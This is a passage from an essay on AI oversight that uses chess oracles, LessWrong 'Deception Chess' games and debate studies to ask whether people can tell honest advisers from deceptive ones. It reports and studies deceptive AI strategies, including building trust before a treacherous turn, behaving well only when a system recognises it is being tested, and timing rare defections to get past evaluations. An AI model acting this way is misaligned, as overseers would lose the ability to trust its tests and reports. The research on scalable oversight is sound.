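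Miller and colleagues say an anti-aligned oracle would most like a "false separating equilibrium", in which the advisee wrongly concludes that the oracle is friendly. This is not strictly an equilibrium, because it requires the advisee to misjudge what a hostile oracle would be willing to do.

### Building a reputation and cashing it in

Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed chess oracles. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has reason to act like a friend for a while, and Sobel works out when an adviser gains from exploiting the reputation it has built.

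In Sobel's model, a friendly adviser always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that a friendly adviser may have reason to lie. His bad adviser always wants the same decision, whatever the facts. Recommending that decision hurts an adviser's reputation even when the recommendation turns out to be right, because bad advisers make it more often. A friendly adviser who wants people to listen later may therefore lie and recommend the opposite. If the future matters enough to her, her advice conveys no information.

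Morris's bad adviser is biased rather than hostile, so it more closely resembles the chess oracle whose only goal is to get the opponent's queen captured. If such oracles were common, a friendly oracle might avoid recommending a good queen capture early in the game so that the advisee would still trust it later.

One natural precaution is to begin with unimportant questions. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analyse repeated advice in which one side controls the stakes, and find that the stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. In their model, however, only the person receiving the advice knows how far the two sides' interests conflict. Starting small gives weaker protection against an adviser with hidden goals, because a patient enemy loses very little by answering unimportant questions honestly.

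The treacherous turn can be an extreme case of an adviser exploiting the trust it has earned. The extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which developers release an AI because it behaved well in a closed test environment. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation".

An adviser's early cooperation may be sincere, as *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The queen-hunting oracle could turn against its advisee in the same way, and an advisee looking for signs of deception beforehand would find none.

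*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of the problem with testing. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. It tests the assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never produces insecure code. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks, a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and cares only about what happens after release, it will behave perfectly in all of them, and a clean record will leave the odds unchanged.

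If a misaligned system cannot tell tests from real use and gains nothing by behaving well, its best policy is to misbehave on about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it causes about ten security flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Realistic tests therefore catch many misaligned systems and limit the harm done by those that pass.

Training may not produce a treacherous turn by itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to induce one by trial-and-error learning in simple environments that rewarded it, but none appeared. The researchers could easily create one by tampering with the training data or by training the system to imitate examples. This is weak evidence about chess, which is a much richer environment, but it suggests that a team might have to teach its anti-aligned oracle to wait before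 giving bad advice.

### How closely chess resembles the door games

A chess oracle knows how far the game has gone, so like an AI that recognises tests, it can behave well early and betray later. But unlike good behaviour in a test, good advice in chess works against an anti-aligned oracle's goal, because it helps the advisee win. Keren's results suggest that this help is often small. One strong move at a random moment added nothing to White's score, so an anti-aligned oracle could give excellent advice at most ordinary moments and save its bad advice for a critical one. A whole game of excellent moves would help the advisee far more.

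In chess, the advisee can also lose what it gained from earlier advice, whereas in the door games it keeps the first prize. Suppose good advice raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.65, and following one disastrous suggestion would then lower it to 0.1. If the advisee accepts that suggestion with probability t and otherwise stays at 0.65, its expected score is 0.65 − 0.55t, which is below 0.5 whenever t is more than about 0.27. So an anti-aligned oracle can benefit from building trust even if the advisee will probably reject the disastrous suggestion. In this respect, most of a chess game is more like the game with the trap.

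Chess becomes more like the game without the trap once the advisee reaches a position it can win alone. An anti-aligned oracle would not willingly help it reach such a position, so reaching one is good evidence that the oracle is friendly, but by then the advisee hardly needs the oracle. How soon this happens depends on the advisee's skill. People like those in Keren's sample, who wasted much of their advantage, would need a very large advantage before they could safely stop listening to the oracle.

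Chess advice can also be partly checked before it is followed, unlike advice about what is behind a closed door. A player can look a few moves ahead and reject the worst suggestions, which lowers l. The result is harder to judge afterward, though, because a move that seems to have worked may have been a mistake that the opponent missed, whereas opening a door shows what was behind it.

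## Was the proposal taken up, and what happened when chess players had dishonest advisers?

Nobody seems to have trained the oracles that Miller and colleagues described, and there is little sign that their proposal influenced later work. The closest tests with people grew out of a 2023 Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. He suggested testing whether chess players improve with advice from three experts, two of whom are lying, as a way to learn whether people could leave alignment research to AI systems they don't trust. A member of the online forum LessWrong who goes by Zane took up the suggestion, and the first write-up appeared within three weeks. *Deception Chess* (2023), by Zane, does not mention the 2020 proposal, although the two designs have a lot in common.

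### Two games with two liars

Zane's format has a weak player, a somewhat stronger computer opponent, and three human advisers who are ideally stronger than both. One adviser is honest and two want the player to lose. The player knows this but doesn't know which adviser is honest. Everyone talks in a shared online chat, so the advisers can attack each other's suggestions.

In the first game, Alex was the advisee, Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and AdamYedidia were the dishonest ones. Zane estimated that the group's ratings ranged very roughly from 800–900 to 1500–1600 on the US Chess Federation's scale, with Alex the weakest. They played Komodo 12, a program that Chess.com rates at 1600, though Zane thought its real strength was more like 1200–1300. The game took about two and a half hours of the three allowed.

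Aphyer planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex later, much like the enemy in Sobel's model of credibility. Both dishonest advisers began by suggesting good opening moves. Adam was the first to give deceptive advice, at move 17, when he suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be White's first big mistake. Zane had looked at two replies to it but missed the one that Komodo played.

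Four moves later, Zane and Adam both wanted to put the queen on an active square in the centre. Aphyer also thought this was clearly the best move, and so argued against it, telling Alex that the queen might get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed this and chose a quieter queen move. When the players checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that the queen could have been trapped, so Aphyer's made-up warning had saved Alex from what might have been a losing blunder.

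Komodo then lost the game to Alex through a series of simple mistakes. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage him. So Alex won partly because a dishonest adviser misread the position and partly because Komodo made its mistakes before the sabotage happened.

Alex tried to judge the moves rather than the people. He avoided anything that looked risky, took it as a strong signal when all three advisers agreed, and believed that at least one of them had suggested every move he played. He recognised many of their suggestions as good moves he would never have considered. But he was poor at telling who was honest. When asked afterwards, he put a 70% probability on Aphyer.

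At move 30, Zane correctly advised pushing a pawn to win a simplified endgame, but the plan involved a sacrifice and everyone was suspicious of it. Alex played something else and won anyway. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better not to recommend correct moves that look like traps. The 2020 proposal raised the same problem for a friendly oracle, which may do best to recommend the second-best move. One reader of the game suggested that the adviser name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious, and offer a safer one as a hedge.

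Adam, one of the liars, once suggested tucking the king into the corner, which the other three all thought was a terrible move. He felt he couldn't back down because, as AdamYedidia explained in a comment, an honest adviser who knows that the other two are lying wouldn't change his mind just because they disagree with him. Without a concrete refutation of the move, he had to keep recommending it, and it became a running joke. A single oracle advising in private would never face this pressure.

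The second game went badly for the advisee, who was new to chess. All three advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, and the opponent was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400. The time limit was again three hours, and the game took a little over two. The advisee had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers had suggested.

At move 22, one of the liars recommended that the advisee's knight take a rook in the corner. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder because White was attacking the advisee's queen. The group was worried about the clock, and the advisee took the rook at once. White took the queen, and checkmate followed eleven moves later.

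Afterwards the beginner was sure that this adviser had been lying, but had not realised that there were supposed to be two liars. On learning this, the beginner correctly identified the second with 90% confidence. These correct judgements came too late to save the beginner's game, whereas Alex had won despite misjudging his advisers.

Zane found the second result somewhat worrying because the liars seemed to have benefited from the wider gap in skill. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued about general strategy instead. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his suggestions were better. Zane wanted to run longer games but never organised a third.

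### Debates over a single position

Richard Willis, another forum member, thought single positions would use people's time better than whole games. A sensible liar tells the truth for most of a game, so the experimenter may see only about three lies in several hours of play. Willis wanted complicated positions with one good move that was good for strategic reasons, since players can check a tactical move by calculating.

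Willis's *AI debate* (2023) gave readers two such positions, each with two "AIs" arguing for different moves. Willis wrote the arguments for both. The exercise was intended for players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com.

The first debate was a fixed text. One side wanted Black to offer an exchange of queens, which was the better move, and the other wanted Black to make the exchange at once. Of the five readers who gave a view, three preferred the immediate exchange, including a player rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, well above the intended level. Willis admitted that the test was not very good, because both moves left Black better off and the lines were too long to follow. One of the two readers who chose correctly did so partly by guessing that the less natural move had come from an engine.

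Another reader, with an estimated Chess.com rating of about 1450, at first favoured the honest side, but then noticed that its analysis had overlooked a strong bishop move and took this as a sign of deception. Willis had simply missed the move. An oracle far stronger than the advisee would make fewer such mistakes, but it would presumably also leave out moves that seemed too obvious to mention, and a suspicious person might take those omissions as deception too.

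In the second debate, readers could ask questions. White had the better position, and the honest side, C, recommended a quiet pawn move to protect another pawn. The dishonest side, D, recommended pushing the same pawn two squares, and claimed that White had to do it now because of a tactical opportunity. The same reader questioned both at length. They asked D about exposing the king and losing the pawn, asked C about different placements of the rooks, and then bluffed by saying that neither could be trusted and that the real choice was between two other moves. The reader trusted D, with about 75% confidence, and played the losing move.

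According to the engine, C's move left White ahead by the equivalent of two pawns, and D's left White behind by two. Either move in the bluff would have left the game even. Since there was as much to gain as to lose, a well-founded 75% confidence would have been more than enough to justify following D. The reader concluded that 75% was far too high, and that catching the lie would have required asking C at least two more questions.

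Willis pointed out that the reader should have used those questions to ask C about the long sequence on which D's case depended, in which Black takes a pawn and White supposedly comes out ahead. The reader accepted the sequence without asking C about it. C had no chance to object, because the rules allowed each side only to answer readers' questions, not to reply to the other side. Even with the engine's help, the reader could not see why Black was winning six moves later. A weaker player, rated about 1400, had sided with the honest adviser in both debates, partly because D had not mentioned that Black's queen could capture the advanced pawn. That capture was harmless to White, so the omission was not a good reason to reject D's advice.

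### How close these tests come to the 2020 design

All the advisers here were people, and their advantage over the advisee in a normal game of chess was far smaller than AlphaZero's would be. The dishonest ones also had to keep up a lie in conversation, which Aphyer found very difficult. Aphyer suspects that people may be specialised for this kind of game, and that it could be among the last things at which AI becomes superhuman. If so, the dishonest advisers may have been weak stand-ins for an anti-aligned oracle at chess but fairly strong ones at deception.

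Miller and colleagues also suggest a version with several advisers at once, in which the hostile oracle gives more of the advice than the friendly one, so using several advisers departs less from their proposal than it seems. In their main experiment, though, the advisee has one oracle and nobody to contradict it, and none of the LessWrong tests tried that setup.

The odds of getting an honest adviser matter more. Miller and colleagues wanted an opponent as strong as the advisee, and a chance of friendliness low enough that blind obedience does worse than ignoring the oracle. The first LessWrong game did not meet this condition. Suppose Alex was rated 850, Komodo 1250 and the honest adviser 1550. The Elo formula then gives Alex an expected score of 0.09 alone, and the honest adviser 0.85 in his place. If Alex had picked one of the three advisers at random and always obeyed, his expected score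 would have been at least 0.85/3, or 0.28, even if the liars always made him lose. That is about three times his expected score if he ignored everyone. Obedience would have matched ignoring them with only about an 11% chance of picking the honest adviser. The ratings are guesses, but the result would hold even if they were far off, because Alex started out much like a player in a nearly lost position.

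A win in such a game is therefore weak evidence that the advisee can tell good advice from bad. One reader of the first game proposed using an opponent weaker than the advisee, arguing that a loss caused by dishonest advice would then be much more damning.

Nobody measured how Alex or the beginner would have done against the same program alone, or with three honest advisers. Another forum member sketched a version that would fix this and needs only one person. The player first establishes a baseline by playing a series of games with an engine of about their own strength as adviser. They then repeat this with stronger and stronger engines, and finally with two engines at once, without knowing which is which. A later commenter suggested replacing all five participants with language models that can consult chess engines of different strengths, which would make it practical to play hundreds of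 games.

The closest study to that so far has a different purpose. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that four language-model agents choosing moves together finished a median of about two pawns ahead of a chess engine. One agent alone finished level with the engine, and a group with one dishonest member finished behind it.

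### Is chess a fair model?

Zane described the beginner's trouble with notation and the shortage of time as confounders. A commenter on the second game objected that they were part of what the experiment should measure, because people who take advice on alignment from AI systems will also be confused about the subject, make elementary errors and run short of time. The commenter added that good advisers have to anticipate such errors, and that it is also a finding if the honest one doesn't dare to say "let's stop and go over the notation" for fear of looking suspicious.

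Others replied that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three trustworthy advisers, so the game would reveal nothing about deception. One compared it to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who has never coded. The objector answered that this might be a better test than chess, because today's researchers may understand superintelligence about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Zane agreed with the critics about notation, arguing that people in the real situation would at least know what they were trying to achieve, but conceded that the time limit was part of the design.

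Games with three honest advisers would largely settle whether confusion alone could explain the defeat. It could if beginners still lost most of those games. However, notation didn't cause the decisive mistake in the second game, where the beginner took the rook despite a clear warning in words.

A more serious doubt is whether argument can help at all once the gap in skill is large. One commenter on that game doubted that debate between AIs is a good safety technique, because the right move depends on details, and a person who can't follow them can only apply general principles, which both sides can appeal to equally well. Willis had the same difficulty while writing the debates. Readers could not follow concrete variations, and arguments from principle were as easy to write for the wrong move as for the right one. The honest side may have an advantage. Someone with experience of games about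 hidden traitors noted that inventing details generally takes more effort than reporting them, and that each invented detail is another chance to be caught in a contradiction. But this only helps if the advisee can recognise a contradiction, and Willis's reader did not recognise one.

Chess may also make the advisee's task too easy. Over a whole game, the advisee sees how earlier advice turned out and can use this to work out who is honest. A commenter on the first game thought this unrepresentative and preferred single moves on which strong players agree and weak players don't. With enough time, the advisers can also more or less play the game out in front of the advisee. Before the first game, forum members had discussed banning demonstration games between advisers, because a plan for aligning a superintelligence couldn't be tried out first. But there is no clear line between a demonstration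 game and an argument in which one adviser says "then you take the knight" and the other says "then he attacks the queen". One suggestion was to limit each adviser to a recommendation and one answer to a question.

One commenter recommended an opponent trained to exploit human errors, such as a weaker version of LeelaQueenOdds, because ordinary chess programs don't set traps for people and the liars had to actively steer their advisee into mistakes. Another asked why the experiment used chess, which has no luck or hidden information, when poker or backgammon would be easier for liars and closer to real life. The reply was that merely competent backgammon players sometimes beat experts, so the experiment would need many more games, and the advisee would learn the game along the way.

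### One adviser or two?

Outside chess, researchers have compared a single adviser of unknown honesty with two opposed ones under much better controls. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges difficult questions about a text they had not read. Experts who had read it argued for an answer and could reveal short quotations. The judges were right 74% of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers.

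Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. After reading a debate, people answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with a simple baseline of 60%, and weaker language models answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made it easier for people to find the truth, which is encouraging because one would expect persuasive liars to make it harder.

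The advisers in these experiments had a text that the judge couldn't see, whereas a chess adviser's advantage is skill, since everybody sees the whole board. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of advantage in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker language models as judges. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued a randomly assigned side. Compared with judges answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when they didn't. Chess resembles the tasks with mixed results, so a second adviser would probably protect a chess player from the worst effects of a dishonest one without necessarily making the advice worth having.

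In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with differing prior beliefs judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers made the judges about 10% more accurate than advice from a single adviser did. It helped people who already held mainstream views more than it helped sceptics.

Neither LessWrong format closely matches these debates. Zane's games had two liars against one honest adviser, and in Willis's open debate the honest side could not answer the lie. The 2020 proposal's main experiment is closer to the single-adviser condition, in which judges consistently did worse.
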